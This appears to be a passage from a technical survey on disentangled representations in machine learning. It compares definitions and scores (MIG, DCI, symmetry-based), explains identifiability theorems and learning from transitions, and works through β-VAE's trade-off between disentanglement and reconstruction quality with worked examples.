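Zhang and Sugiyama (2023), in *A Category-theoretical Meta-analysis of Definitions of Disentanglement*, ask which of these requirements are essential. They assume that the code has one part per factor and that it is known in advance which part belongs to which factor. The code is modular if each part is a function of its own factor alone. It is explicit if some decoder, linear or not, can recover all the factors from the whole code. This is a looser condition than Ridgeway and Mozer's, which requires a simple readout. Zhang and Sugiyama argue that modularity and explicitness together are the core of disentanglement, and they use four example codes to show what happens when a code doesn't meet both conditions.

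The first example is a constant code, which gives the same output for every state. It is perfectly modular, since no part depends on the wrong factor, but it is useless. The second, a rotated code, is explicit because one can undo the rotation, but each part mixes several factors. In the third, a duplicated code, every part contains a copy of all the factors. The decoder can read the column from the first part and the row from the second, so it works part by part even though the encoder is not modular.

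The fourth code, whose first part is (x, x) and second part is y, is redundant but meets both requirements. Its only drawback is that some values, such as ((2, 5), 3), correspond to no state of the world. This matters to someone who wants to create new pictures by choosing values freely, but hardly matters if the goal is only to read the factors.

They also proved that a modular and explicit encoder always has a modular decoder, one that recovers each factor from its own part of the code alone. To prove this for the column, suppose two columns gave the same first part. If the object moved from one column to the other while its row and colour stayed the same, the other parts of the code would not change, because they do not depend on the column. The two states would then have identical codes, and no decoder could tell them apart, which contradicts explicitness. So the first part must be different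 for every column.

The theorem resolves much of the disagreement over compactness, because if a "part" can span several dimensions, a separate requirement that each factor be readable from one part is unnecessary. But the theorem assumes that every combination of factor values can occur. Suppose the colour in some world always equals the column. A code with a constant first part and the colour in the second is then modular and explicit, but the column cannot be read from the first part.

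Zhang and Sugiyama found that the symmetry definition has the same structure, with the parts of the group in place of the list of factors. But it has a counterpart only to modularity. A constant code satisfies the definition, since every transformation can act on it by doing nothing. To rule this out, they suggest requiring that different transformations act differently on the code.

The table applies the main definitions to seven codes for an object with column x and row y. All combinations of x and y are equally common, except in the last line. Semicolons separate the parts of each code.

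| Code | Independent dimensions | Robust to intervention | Modular and explicit | Also one dimension per factor | Symmetry definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separated: x; y | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Constant: 0; 0 | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Rotated: x − y; x + y | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Duplicated: (x, y); (x, y) | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Redundant: (x, x); y | no | yes | yes | no | yes |
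| Curved: x; y + x² | no | no | no | no | no |
| Separated, with x and y correlated | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The symmetry definition accepts six of the seven because it requires only that suitable subspaces exist. In the duplicated code, for example, the two copies of x form one subspace and the two copies of y form another. The other definitions that mention factors fix the parts in advance. Most of the disagreement in the table comes from this difference, not from how the definitions interpret separation.

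### Three scores

Trained models nearly always meet these yes-or-no definitions only partly, so the three scores below measure how closely a model meets them. Computing any of the scores requires the true factor values, so researchers mostly use synthetic data sets such as dSprites.

The β-VAE paper of 2017 introduced a score based on a classifier. One picks a factor k and draws M pairs of pictures in which k has the same value and everything else varies at random. One then encodes all the pictures and averages the absolute differences between the two codes in each pair:

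(1/M) Σ |z⁽¹⁾ − z⁽²⁾|

The sum runs over the M pairs. If a single dimension stores k, its average difference is close to zero. A simple linear classifier receives many such averages and predicts which factor stayed fixed, and its accuracy is the score. The weakness, as Chen and colleagues noted, is that the classifier can succeed even when no dimension's average is close to zero, as long as each factor produces a different pattern.

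Chen and colleagues proposed the mutual information gap instead, which uses no classifier. The entropy H(v) of a factor is the uncertainty about its value, in bits. The mutual information I(z; v) is the amount by which knowing a dimension z reduces that uncertainty. For each of the K factors, one takes the most informative dimension and subtracts the information in the runner-up:

MIG = (1/K) Σₖ [ I(best dimension; vₖ) − I(second-best dimension; vₖ) ] / H(vₖ)

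In the mutual information gap, a factor contributes 1 if one dimension determines it and no other dimension has any information about it, and 0 if two dimensions tie as the most informative about it. The gap therefore mainly measures compactness.

The third score, called DCI after disentanglement, completeness and informativeness, is due to Eastwood and Williams. It relies on a probe, a predictor that learns to read the factors off the code. Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022), in *DCI-ES*, give the formulas. Let R_ij be the importance of dimension i for predicting factor j, scaled so that the importances for each factor add up to 1. Dividing row i by its sum gives the shares P_ij, and

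D_i = 1 − H_K(P_i), where H_K(P_i) = −Σⱼ P_ij log_K P_ij.

The logarithm has base K, the number of factors, so D_i is 1 if dimension i matters for only one factor and 0 if it matters equally for all of them. The overall disentanglement, D, is the average of the D_i weighted by each dimension's importance. Completeness, C, applies the same formula to the columns of R, with the number of dimensions as the logarithm's base. Informativeness is 1 minus the probe's prediction error.

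For a code with two factors and importance rows (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), the entropy of each row is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.137 + 0.332 = 0.469, so D = 1 − 0.469 = 0.53. This is surprisingly low, given that nine tenths of each dimension's importance is for one factor. If importance means the size of a linear probe's weights, a rotation of just over 6 degrees produces these rows.

Rotating the separated code by 45 degrees gives ((x − y)/√2, (x + y)/√2). To recover x, a linear probe adds the two numbers and divides by √2. To recover y, it subtracts the first from the second and divides by √2. Both dimensions matter equally for both factors, so each row is (0.5, 0.5) with an entropy of 1, and D = 0. Informativeness is still perfect. Eastwood and colleagues found the same pattern when they mixed the true factors of MPI3D linearly. In theory this mixture has D = 0, but with real probes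 it scored between 0.11 and 0.17.

This code counts as fully disentangled under the symmetry definition, for the same reason as the mixed code. Each kind of step always moves it in one fixed direction, which need not line up with a dimension. Yet the code has the worst possible score by another standard.

Calculating the scores by hand for some codes from the grid world makes the differences clearer. Here each factor has four equally common values, the classifier's inputs are averages over many pairs, and the DCI probe recovers every factor exactly and relies equally on equally informative dimensions.

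| Code | Classifier accuracy | MIG | D | C | Symmetry definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (x, y, c) | near 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| Mixed: (x + y, y + c, x + c) | near 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| Circle code, two numbers per factor | near 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.61 | yes |
| Packed: (4x + y, c) | near 100% | 1 | 0.58 | 1 | no |

The classifier score cannot tell these codes apart. In the mixed code, if x stays fixed, the middle number changes by about 1.8 on average and the other two by 1.25. A different number changes most for each fixed factor, and the classifier needs no more than that. (It does fail at a rotation of exactly 45 degrees if both factors are equally spread out, because the two dimensions then change equally in either case. At 30 degrees it succeeds again, although D is only about 0.05.)

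The mutual information gap gives the maximum score to the packed code, the only one the symmetry definition rejects, and zero to the circle code, which Higgins and colleagues offered as their ideal. In the circle code, two dimensions each carry 1.5 of a factor's 2 bits, so there is no gap between them. In the packed code, one dimension determines both column and row, which the gap does not penalise. *FAVAE*, a 2019 paper on disentangling sequences, reported that in practice, too, strong regularisation could gather all the factors in one dimension and raise the gap, and it had to exclude such cases from its comparison.

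DCI does best on these examples, but its result depends on the probe. Eastwood and Williams used either Lasso, a form of linear regression, or random forests, which combine many decision trees. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello and colleagues, 2020) used gradient boosted trees. Eastwood and colleagues tested several probes on photographs from MPI3D. With a neural network as the probe, β-VAE's code had a D of 0.46 and the raw pixels 0.22. With a random forest, the pixels scored higher, at 0.84 against 0.39 for β-VAE. Hardly anyone would call raw pixels a disentangled code, but they presumably score well here because a forest can rely on a few telltale pixels for each factor.

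In a second paper, *Enriching Disentanglement* (2023), Zhang and Sugiyama tried to match scores to definitions by translating a logical definition into a number piece by piece. "Equals" becomes a distance, "and" becomes a sum, "for all" becomes an average or a maximum, and "there exists" becomes the smallest achievable value. For modularity, the result is the distance to the nearest modular code.

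They give the example of an encoder that maps the factor values (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) to the codes (1, 2), (3, 4), (5, 6) and (7, 8). The first number should depend only on the first factor, but it goes from 1 to 3 when the second factor changes. The nearest modular code by squared distance has first numbers of 2, 2, 6 and 6 and second numbers of 4, 6, 4 and 6. The encoder's code differs from it by 1 in every first number and by 2 in every second number, so the average squared distance is 1 + 4 = 5. Only a modular code scores 0. Multiplying the code by ten increases the raw score, so raw scores aren't directly comparable between models.

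### When the factors are correlated

Every score in the table above is for independent factors. Suppose instead that half of the objects are red and half are blue, that half are on the left and half are on the right, and that 90% are either red and on the left or blue and on the right. The code (position, colour) separates the factors perfectly, but its dimensions are not independent, since they share 0.53 bits of information.

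One independent code for this world has colour as its first dimension, and its second records whether the object is in the usual place for its colour. The second dimension is "usual" for 90% of red objects and 90% of blue ones, so the two are independent, and together they contain all the information. But painting a red object blue changes both dimensions. This code therefore meets the independence definition even though it mixes the factors, while the code most people would want does not.

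Scores based on mutual information have a similar problem. The perfect code (position, colour) gets a mutual information gap of 1 − 0.53 = 0.47, because the second most informative dimension also has information about each factor. Ridgeway and Mozer's modularity score, which compares each dimension's squared information about the other factors with its squared information about its main factor, falls from 1 to 0.72. With the same encoder, the change in the data alone lowers both scores.

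Almudévar and Ortega (2024), in *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation*, trace this to the definition of modularity as "information about at most one factor". If a dimension stores the shape of a banana, it inevitably reveals that the fruit is probably yellow. They replace the condition with one that holds the intended factor fixed. Let Zⱼ be the part of the code for factor Yᵢ, and X the input. The part must be

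- minimal: I(Zⱼ; X | Yᵢ) = 0, so for someone who already knows the factor, the part adds nothing about the input;
- sufficient: I(Yᵢ; X | Zⱼ) = 0, so for someone who already knows the part, the input adds nothing about the factor.

The code (position, colour) meets both conditions however strong the correlation. The "usual place" dimension is not sufficient for position, because recovering position from it also requires the colour. Minimality has the further advantage of excluding information about aspects of the picture not listed as factors, such as shadows and backgrounds, which most older definitions ignore.

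In *The Trade-off Between Covariate Dependence and Latent Structure in Representation Learning*, Łazęcka and Szczurek (August 2026) study what is lost by requiring independence anyway. They consider linear changes to a code that aim to match each dimension with one labelled variable, measuring the match by correlation. They prove that the match is best with no constraint on the code, at most as good if the dimensions must be uncorrelated, and worst if each dimension must also have zero correlation with every variable but its own.

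For two variables with a correlation of 0.8 and a code that contains both exactly, the formulas give each dimension a correlation of 1 with its variable when there are no constraints. If the dimensions must be uncorrelated, the best possible correlation is 0.89, and each dimension also has a correlation of 0.45 with the wrong variable. If each dimension may correlate only with its own variable, the best possible correlation falls to 0.6. The theorem covers only linear changes, but a method that trains for independence on correlated data faces the same conflict.

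Łazęcka and Szczurek mention work with a milder requirement, that every combination of dimension values can occur, however rarely. The code (position, colour) passes this test, since even red objects on the right occur. The "usual place" code also passes, so the test is a useful check but too weak for a definition.

### Which definition for which purpose

The choice between definitions depends on how the code will be used, as the rotated code illustrates. A network that starts with a linear layer can undo a rotation in that layer, so it makes no difference to such a network whether factors line up with dimensions. A decision tree splits on one dimension at a time, so a rotation makes its task much harder. Eastwood and colleagues measured this with an explicitness score, which is higher when a probe needs less capacity to reach its lowest error. On the linearly mixed factors of MPI3D, the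 score was 1.0 for neural networks and 0.72 for random forests. A person who inspects a code, or edits a picture by changing one dimension, also works with one dimension at a time. For these uses, the strict requirement of Chen and colleagues for one dimension per factor makes sense.

If the code is only input for another network, I agree with Ridgeway and Mozer, and with Zhang and Sugiyama, that modularity and explicitness with parts of any size seem enough. Ease of use may then matter more than either. On MPI3D with neural network probes, β-VAE had three times the D of a plain VAE (0.46 against 0.15) but almost the same explicitness (0.74 against 0.71). Explicitness also correlated at 0.96 with performance on 14 simple downstream tasks, much more strongly than D or C did. That comparison is biased towards explicitness, since the tasks were simple functions of the factors and the researchers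 solved them with the same kind of simple probe.

The definition by Higgins and colleagues is the best one for an agent that has to predict the results of its actions, because it is the only one of these definitions that specifies how a representation must change when the world changes. The causal definition by Suter and colleagues suits a system that will meet familiar factors in new proportions, such as a robot whose next batch of objects comes from a different printer. Scores based on mutual information are riskier for such a system. Zhang and Sugiyama point out that these scores assume that the distribution of factors is fixed, although it may differ between training and use.

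Recent work has mostly moved away from requiring one dimension per factor. *Disentanglement Beyond Static vs. Dynamic* (Barami, Berman and colleagues, 2025) compares models of video, audio and time series, and allows a factor such as hair colour to occupy several dimensions. It computes DCI for groups of dimensions and adds tests that swap one group between two recordings to check whether only the intended factor changes. For language models, the survey *Bridging Compositional and Distributional Semantics* (Zhang, Carvalho and Freitas, 2025) calls for a subspace for each factor, such as sentiment or tense, plus one for everything else. Changing one subspace should produce the desired value with high probability and leave the other factors nearly unchanged.

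*Towards a Unified Representation Evaluation Framework Beyond Downstream Tasks* (2025) notes that the strict definition often applies only to toy data sets with predefined factors. For videos without predefined factors, Barami and colleagues used vision-language models to propose the factors, label them, and judge whether a swap had worked. This method can score codes for real videos, but the scores depend on which factors the judging model detects.

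## What can be learned from which data: the theorems

Identifiability theorems address whether a system can learn a disentangled code from the data it has. Factors are identifiable if the data determine them up to harmless changes, such as a different order or different units. Most of these theorems assume unlimited data and a model that fits the data perfectly, so they describe what the data contain rather than how well real networks train.

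### Why pictures alone are not enough

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that unlabelled pictures do not identify the factors without further assumptions. They consider two or more independent factors z = (z₁, …, z_d), with density p(z) = p(z₁) × … × p(z_d). According to their theorem, there are infinitely many one-to-one functions f from the possible factor values to themselves such that

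- f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, and
- every output of f depends on every factor, so ∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ ≠ 0 for all i and j, at almost every point.

The simplest case has two factors. Suppose an object's position x and brightness b follow independent bell curves (Gaussians) with mean 0 and variance 1. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives

u = (x − b)/√2 and v = (x + b)/√2.

Both u and v have variance ½ + ½ = 1, and their covariance is half the variance of x minus half the variance of b, which is 0. For Gaussians this makes them independent, so (u, v) has the same distribution as (x, b). But moving the object changes both u and v.

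Instead of starting from x and b, another program could start from u and v, compute x = (u + v)/√2 and b = (v − u)/√2, and then draw the same picture. If both programs receive independent standard Gaussians, they produce the same pictures equally often. Even with infinitely many pictures, a method that receives only the pictures cannot determine which program drew them, and a code that separates the inputs of one program mixes the inputs of the other.

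Rotation alone doesn't work for every distribution. Two uniform factors fill a square, for example, and a rotated square has a different outline. The general proof therefore converts the factors to Gaussians first:

1. Replace each factor value by the probability of a value no larger than it. This gives independent uniform numbers between 0 and 1.
2. Convert each uniform number to a standard Gaussian one.
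3. Multiply by an orthogonal matrix (a rotation or reflection) with no zero entries, which leaves the distribution of independent standard Gaussians unchanged.
4. Undo step 2 and then step 1.

Only step 3 combines different factors, and the other steps cannot undo the mixing because they treat each number separately. With two uniform factors and a 45-degree rotation, the values (0.5, 0.9) become (0.182, 0.818). Increasing only the first factor from 0.5 to 0.9 changes both outputs, giving (0.5, 0.965). Infinitely many matrices are suitable, so there are infinitely many such functions.

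Hyvärinen and Pajunen proved a similar result in 1999 for nonlinear independent component analysis (ICA), the problem of recovering independent sources from an unknown nonlinear mixture. According to Locatello's thesis, *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (2021), the newer theorem also shows that the competing solutions can be completely entangled with each other, and it applies even when a picture depends on chance as well as on the factors.

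The code (u, v) satisfies the symmetry definition, as do other rotated codes, but the problem remains. Rotating (x, b) by an angle that grows with the distance from the centre also leaves the Gaussian distribution unchanged. However, a step to the right then moves the code in a direction that depends on the starting point, which the definition does not allow.

The theorem covers only independent factors, although Locatello and colleagues expected a similar result for dependent ones. It also places no restrictions on how the factors produce pictures, and real pictures may have structure that a method can use. Locatello and colleagues concluded that success requires assumptions about both the model and the data. The model must favour some solutions over others, and those solutions must be the true ones for the data. In experiments with more than 12,000 trained models, they found no reliable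 way to identify the well-disentangled models without labels.

### Assumptions that make the factors identifiable

One remedy is to train on pairs of pictures. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Locatello, Poole and colleagues, 2020) assumes that the two pictures in a pair share some factors, while the other k factors take new random values. In the Gaussian example with k = 1, either position or brightness changes within each pair. Either change alters both u and v, so a model that uses u and v as its factors and changes only one at a time cannot reproduce the data.

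Their theorem requires a smooth and reversible drawing process, factors with continuous distributions, and a known k. The changes must also be varied enough to single out each factor. If lighting and camera height always changed together, a model could not separate them. Under these conditions, every model of this form that matches the distribution of pairs gives each factor its own dimension. The dimensions may be in any order, and each may be a one-to-one rescaling of its factor.

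The theorem does not require labels for which factors changed, whereas an earlier guarantee by Shu and colleagues required annotations of how the pictures were related. In practice k is usually unknown, so the researchers adapted β-VAE to estimate which factors a pair shares. Their method measures the difference between the two codes in each dimension and sets a threshold halfway between the largest and smallest differences. It treats dimensions with differences below the threshold as shared and averages them across the pair. This estimate assumes only that some factors stayed the same, and the theorem does not cover it.

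Work on nonlinear ICA uses an auxiliary variable recorded with each picture, such as a class label or the time. The factors must be independent at each value of this variable, but their distributions must change with it. Suppose position has variance 1 in the morning and 4 in the evening, while brightness always has variance 1. In the evening the covariance of u and v is (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5, so a method that requires independence at both times can reject this 45-degree rotation. To exclude all nonlinear mixtures, the auxiliary variable has to change the distributions in enough different ways. Hyvärinen and colleagues proved in 2018 that the factors are then identifiable even if the form of the mixture is unknown.

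Baumgartner, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Dynamical Systems*, rely instead on sparse dependencies. They want to recover the parameters of a physical system, such as masses and spring constants, from recordings of its movement. Suppose the parameter θ₁ affects only the variable s₁, and θ₂ affects only s₂. A model that stores half the sum and half the difference of the parameters needs both numbers to predict either variable, which makes four dependencies instead of two. The theorem considers models that reproduce the movement exactly with no more dependencies than the real system. Such a model must give each parameter its own dimension, up to order and rescaling, if

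⋂ₐ Pa(a) = {i} for every parameter i,

where a runs over the variables that i affects and Pa(a) is the set of parameters that affect a. In words, no other parameter may affect everything that i affects. (The theorem also requires the parameters to have sufficiently distinct effects.)

The condition fails if θ₂ affects both s₁ and s₂. A model can then store θ₁ + θ₂ in place of θ₁ without adding a dependency. But if θ₂ affects s₁ only during collisions, this mixed code needs an extra dependency when there is no collision, so a model whose dependencies vary with the state can rule it out.

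Baumgartner and colleagues tested this on four simulated systems, with eight training runs for each. A method with fixed dependencies separated the parameters well in the two systems that met the condition as stated above. Only their own method, whose dependencies vary with the state, separated them consistently in all four. All methods predicted the movement about equally well, so accurate prediction did not require a disentangled code. They did not test whether separation helps with later tasks, and their theorem requires knowing the number of parameters in advance.

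Geometric assumptions can make it possible to recover the factors from single, unlabelled pictures. In *When is Unsupervised Disentanglement Possible?*, Horan, Richardson and Weiss (2021) assume that the process that draws the pictures is a local isometry, meaning that it preserves small distances. Equally small changes in any two factors then change the picture by equal distances, in directions at right angles to each other. Two codes that meet this condition can differ only by a shift, a rotation or a reflection. If the factors are independent and not Gaussian, rotating them generally makes them dependent, as with the square, so requiring independence also determines the rotation. Gaussian factors can stay independent when rotated, as in the 45-degree example. In their experiments on many constructed data sets, a method that directly optimised local isometry and independence consistently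 recovered the factors, while ordinary deep autoencoders did not.

Local isometry is a strict condition, since the same step in position changes more pixels for a large object than for a small one. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) keeps only the right-angle condition, along with independence. Its result is compatible with the impossibility theorem, although the paper presents it as a direct challenge. The theorem allows drawing processes that violate the right-angle condition. *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) derives guarantees from the drawing process and allows a broad range of factor distributions, so a correlation between position and colour, for instance, need not be an obstacle.

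### Why an agent needs to see transitions

The symmetry definition requires the code to have separate parts and the group to act on the code. *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments* (Caselles-Dupré, Garcia-Ortiz and Filliat, 2019) argues that still pictures cannot determine how the group acts. Suppose an object can be red, green or blue. In one world, a colour step turns red into green, green into blue and blue into red. In another, the step goes through the colours in the opposite order. Both worlds have the same states and group, and can produce the same pictures. To tell them apart, a system needs transitions, each consisting of a picture, an action and the next picture.

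They proved that for any code and action learned from still pictures, there are other worlds with the same pictures in which that combination fails. (Their count of such worlds is too high. For three hues it gives five, but there is only one other cyclic order. One is enough for the argument.)

The code by itself may still work. With three hues spaced evenly around a circle, reversing the order only means turning the other way. With four hues, the code can fail. Suppose it stores red, yellow, green and blue as 1, i, −1 and −i, but a colour step actually goes from red to green to yellow to blue. The step would have to turn 1 into −1 and −1 into i, but any linear operation that turns 1 into −1 must turn −1 into 1. The paper's title also goes slightly beyond its proof, since a system could learn from recordings of another agent if they include the actions.

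Caselles-Dupré and colleagues experimented on the wrap-around grid without the colours. They first trained a CCI-VAE on still pictures, and it learned the two coordinates, as it had for Higgins and colleagues. A separate network then learned from transitions how each step changes the code, including the jump at the edge.

A linear code for this world needs four dimensions, two for the column and two for the row. If the column is encoded in only one dimension, a step can only multiply that number by a constant, and a full trip around the grid must restore the original value. The constant must therefore be 1, in which case the number never changes, or −1, in which case it can at best distinguish odd columns from even ones. The paper's proof omits the −1 case. CCI-VAE used only two dimensions even when given four.

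The researchers therefore built Forward-VAE, which learns a matrix A for each of the four actions. Its training objective includes the squared error (A·zₜ − zₜ₊₁)², where zₜ is the code before the action and zₜ₊₁ the code after it. They fixed the layout of the matrices in advance, so that horizontal steps could change only two of the code's dimensions and vertical steps only the other two. The learned matrices were very close to 60-degree rotations, with a mean squared difference of about 10⁻⁴. When the researchers let the model learn every entry, the code remained linear but mixed the two coordinates. Transitions were therefore enough to learn an equivariant code here, but separating the coordinates depended on the fixed layout.

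As a simple downstream task, they trained random forests to predict the action from two consecutive codes. With enough data and large enough trees, the forests reached 100% accuracy with every code, even an ordinary autoencoder's. The two-dimensional disentangled code did best with little data, and the linear one did best with small trees, but the advantages were slight.

### Learning the group from transitions

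Quessard, Barrett and Clements (2020), in *Learning Disentangled Representations and Group Structure of Dynamical Environments*, removed the fixed layout. They represent each action as a product of rotations, one for every pair of code dimensions, so a four-dimensional code has six angles per action. They learn these angles together with the encoder and decoder. The model encodes one picture, applies the matrices for the next few actions, and learns to reconstruct the resulting pictures.

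They encourage separation by adding a penalty equal to the sum of the squares of all an action's angles except the largest, so an action that rotates only one pair of dimensions has no penalty. After training on a ten-by-ten grid, the vertical steps rotated dimensions 1 and 4 by 36 degrees, a tenth of a full turn, and the horizontal steps rotated dimensions 2 and 3. Without the penalty, the model still learned the structure of the grid but spread each action over many angles.

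A variant of this experiment shows that the still-picture methods had relied on overlap between pictures. An object in one column covers many of the same pixels as an object in the next, which reveals that the columns are neighbours. Quessard and colleagues removed this overlap by replacing each picture with a list containing a single 1 to mark the object's position. CCI-VAE then found no structure, while the method trained on transitions still recovered the grid.

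The model was also trained on pictures of a teapot that could rotate about three axes, in front of a background that could take any of five colours. It represented all the rotations in the same three dimensions and the colour changes in the other two, as the symmetry definition requires.

The penalty also helps determine which decomposition the model finds, which the definition does not specify. It favours codes in which each available action is simple, so an agent that could move only diagonally on a five-by-five grid should learn diagonal axes. The method assumes that rotations can represent the group. The number of angles per action grows with the square of the number of dimensions, reaching 4,950 at 100 dimensions.

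Tonnaer, Pérez Rey and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying and Learning Linear Symmetry-Based Disentanglement*, developed a score for linear symmetry-based disentanglement (LSBD). Suppose transformations g₁, …, g_N produce N pictures from one starting picture. The score encodes each picture and undoes its transformation in the code. If the code is equivariant, all the results coincide, so the score measures how far apart they are:

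D = (1/N) Σₙ ‖ρ(gₙ)⁻¹·h(xₙ) − M‖².

Here h(xₙ) is the code of picture n, ρ(gₙ) is the matrix for its transformation, and M is the average of the results. The full score, where zero is perfect, also rescales distances and takes the smallest value over all suitable sets of matrices.

The circle code stores four columns as 1, i, −1 and −i. Undoing the steps multiplies these by 1, −i, −1 and i, which gives 1 every time, so D = 0. For a code that places the columns along a line, at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, the same multiplication gives −1.5, 0.5i, −0.5 and 1.5i. Their spread is 0.75 before rescaling, and no other rotation speed gives a smaller spread.

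Tonnaer and colleagues used the same quantity as a training objective in their model, LSBD-VAE. The model learns mostly from unlabelled pictures and adds this objective for the few whose transformations are known. On three simulated data sets, it scored very well with a small number of labelled pairs or some recorded walks, while none of the standard VAE methods scored well. However, the user must specify the whole group and its decomposition in advance, so the model learns where the parts belong in the code but not what they are.

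Tonnaer and colleagues also had trouble getting the earlier methods to work on new data. Forward-VAE scored 0.012 on the data it was designed for but gave no reasonable results on their five data sets. The method of Quessard and colleagues did fairly well on three of the five.

*Equivariance by Contrast* (Schmidt, Schneider and Bethge, 2025) does not use action labels. It trains on batches of before-and-after pairs, and the only requirement is that the same unknown action produced the change in every pair in a batch. The model encodes the pairs, uses least squares to find the matrix that best maps the "before" codes to the "after" codes, and applies that matrix to the code of a new example. It then has to pick out the correct result from many alternatives.

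Suppose each observation is a one-to-one function of a hidden vector x, and each action g multiplies x by a matrix R(g). If the data are varied enough and the model fits perfectly, this method is guaranteed to learn the code Lx, for some invertible matrix L, and the action L·R(g)·L⁻¹. The matrix L may mix the factors, so the code need not have one dimension per factor. The code still satisfies the symmetry definition if the hidden vector does, but the separate subspaces still have to be found.

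In simulations with three-dimensional groups, including non-commutative ones, the codes explained more than 99% of the variance in the hidden vectors. Schmidt and colleagues then used images of simple shapes that shift and turn. The correct image was among the predicted code's five nearest neighbours, out of 20,000 candidates, 99.9% of the time, compared with 0.4% for standard contrastive training. The model identified shape and size less accurately than the standard method (74% against almost 100%), and its accuracy fell to about 20% as the number of objects grew. The shapes had no symmetries, so the experiment avoided the difficulty that Bouchacourt and colleagues found with continuous encoders.

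### Outside simulated data

These methods make different demands on whoever collects the data:

| Method | Training data | What the user must know |
|---|---|---|
| Forward-VAE | Transitions with labelled actions | Which part of the code each action may change |
| Quessard and colleagues | Transitions with labelled actions | That rotations can represent the group |
| LSBD-VAE | Pictures, a few with labelled transformations | The group and its decomposition |
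| Equivariance by Contrast | Before-and-after pairs | Which pairs share an action |

Action labels are probably the easiest to get, since a robot has a record of its own commands. Pairs that share an action are also plausible in some sciences. Schmidt and colleagues mention measurements of cells before and after the same gene knockout. But a command does not always have the same effect. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues point out that adding an object to their grid would break the symmetry whenever the agent came near it. They suggest starting from the symmetry that remains elsewhere and accepting an approximate code.

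Pairs of nearby video frames only roughly satisfy the assumptions of the theorem on pairs. For example, when the camera turns, the position of every object in the picture changes at once. Locatello and colleagues accept that their assumptions may fail in practice. Most of the theorems also require that the observation determines the factors, but a single picture does not determine them when one object hides another.

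The assumptions are also hard to check. If no model that meets them can reproduce the data, they are wrong. But a good fit does not prove them right because, by the impossibility theorem, an entangled model can fit equally well. Confirming them requires labels, interventions or knowledge of how the data arose.

Tests on realistic data remain limited. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) noted that research relied mostly on synthetic data sets, and the four systems Baumgartner and colleagues used in 2026 were still simulated. Tonnaer and colleagues did test LSBD-VAE on COIL-100, a collection of object photographs, and it separated rotation from object identity well. But each photograph shows a single object from one of 72 known angles, and the training used all the angle labels.

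## Training experiments: disentanglement against reconstruction quality

The impossibility theorem rules out any guarantee of disentanglement from unlabelled images, but β-VAE and its successors often separated position, size and colour in simple images without labels. This usually made the reconstructions blurrier. If disentanglement always had this effect, it would not be worthwhile for an agent, which may need the detail that the blur removes.

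### The β-VAE objective

For each picture x, the encoder of a VAE outputs a bell curve q(z|x) over codes, with its own mean and variance in every dimension. Training draws a code z from this curve and passes it to the decoder, which outputs a distribution p(x|z) over pictures. β-VAE maximises the average over the training pictures of

E[log p(x|z)] − β · KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z) ).

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. If the decoder's distribution is a Gaussian centred on the reconstructed image, this term equals a constant minus the squared error divided by twice the decoder's assumed noise variance.

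The second term penalises encoder outputs that differ from a fixed distribution p(z), the prior, which has mean 0 and variance 1 in every dimension. For a dimension with mean μ and variance s², the divergence is

½ (μ² + s² − ln s² − 1).

The divergence for a dimension is zero if μ = 0 and s² = 1 for every picture, but then the dimension gives the decoder only noise. To store information, the encoder has to move the means of different pictures apart or reduce the noise, and either change raises the divergence. The term therefore penalises information, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits), and β sets the strength of the penalty. With β = 1, the model is a plain VAE.

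Higgins and colleagues derived the objective by requiring the model to reconstruct its input as well as possible while keeping the divergence below a limit. β is the multiplier that enforces the limit. Its best value depends on the data and the network, and they used 5 for images of chairs, 20 for computer-generated faces and 250 for photographs of celebrities. They acknowledged from the start that a tight limit removes fine detail from the reconstructions.

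### A linear example

A model solvable by hand makes the effect of β clearer. Suppose the data consist of three independent, normally distributed signals with variances 4, 1 and 0.25. The encoder and decoder are linear, and the decoder assumes noise with variance 0.1. Lucas, Tucker and colleagues (2019) proved in *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse* that each dimension of the best linear VAE stores one principal component. Principal components are the perpendicular directions in which the data vary most, and here they are the three signals.

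Storing a signal of variance λ with a mean squared error of D takes at least ½ ln(λ/D) nats, so its total cost is

D / (2 × 0.1) + β · ½ ln(λ/D).

Setting the derivative with respect to D to zero gives D = 0.1β. If the signal's variance is below 0.1β, the loss is lowest when nothing is stored, and the error then equals the signal's variance.

| Signal variance | Error, β = 1 | Nats, β = 1 | Error, β = 4 | Nats, β = 4 |
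|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.1 | 1.84 | 0.4 | 1.15 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.15 | 0.4 | 0.46 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Total | 0.3 | 3.45 | 1.05 | 1.61 |

Raising β to 4 more than triples the reconstruction error. The weakest signal disappears from the code at β = 2.5, the next weakest at β = 10 and the strongest at β = 40. Researchers call this loss of signals posterior collapse.

β and the assumed noise appear only as a product in these results. *Posterior Collapse of a Linear Latent Variable Model* (2022) derives an exact condition for collapse and finds the same pairing. Lucas and colleagues add that for a decoder with bell-curve noise, one can always replace β with a different noise variance and learning rate and get identical training steps. A β-VAE with β = 4 and noise of 0.1 is therefore much the same model as a plain VAE with noise of 0.4. According to *Learning Dynamics in Linear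 VAE* (2023), a linear model generalises best when this product matches the noise actually present in the data. More data may not rescue a model with too high a β, since *High-dimensional Asymptotics of VAEs* (2023) finds a long plateau on which extra examples hardly improve the recovery of the signal.

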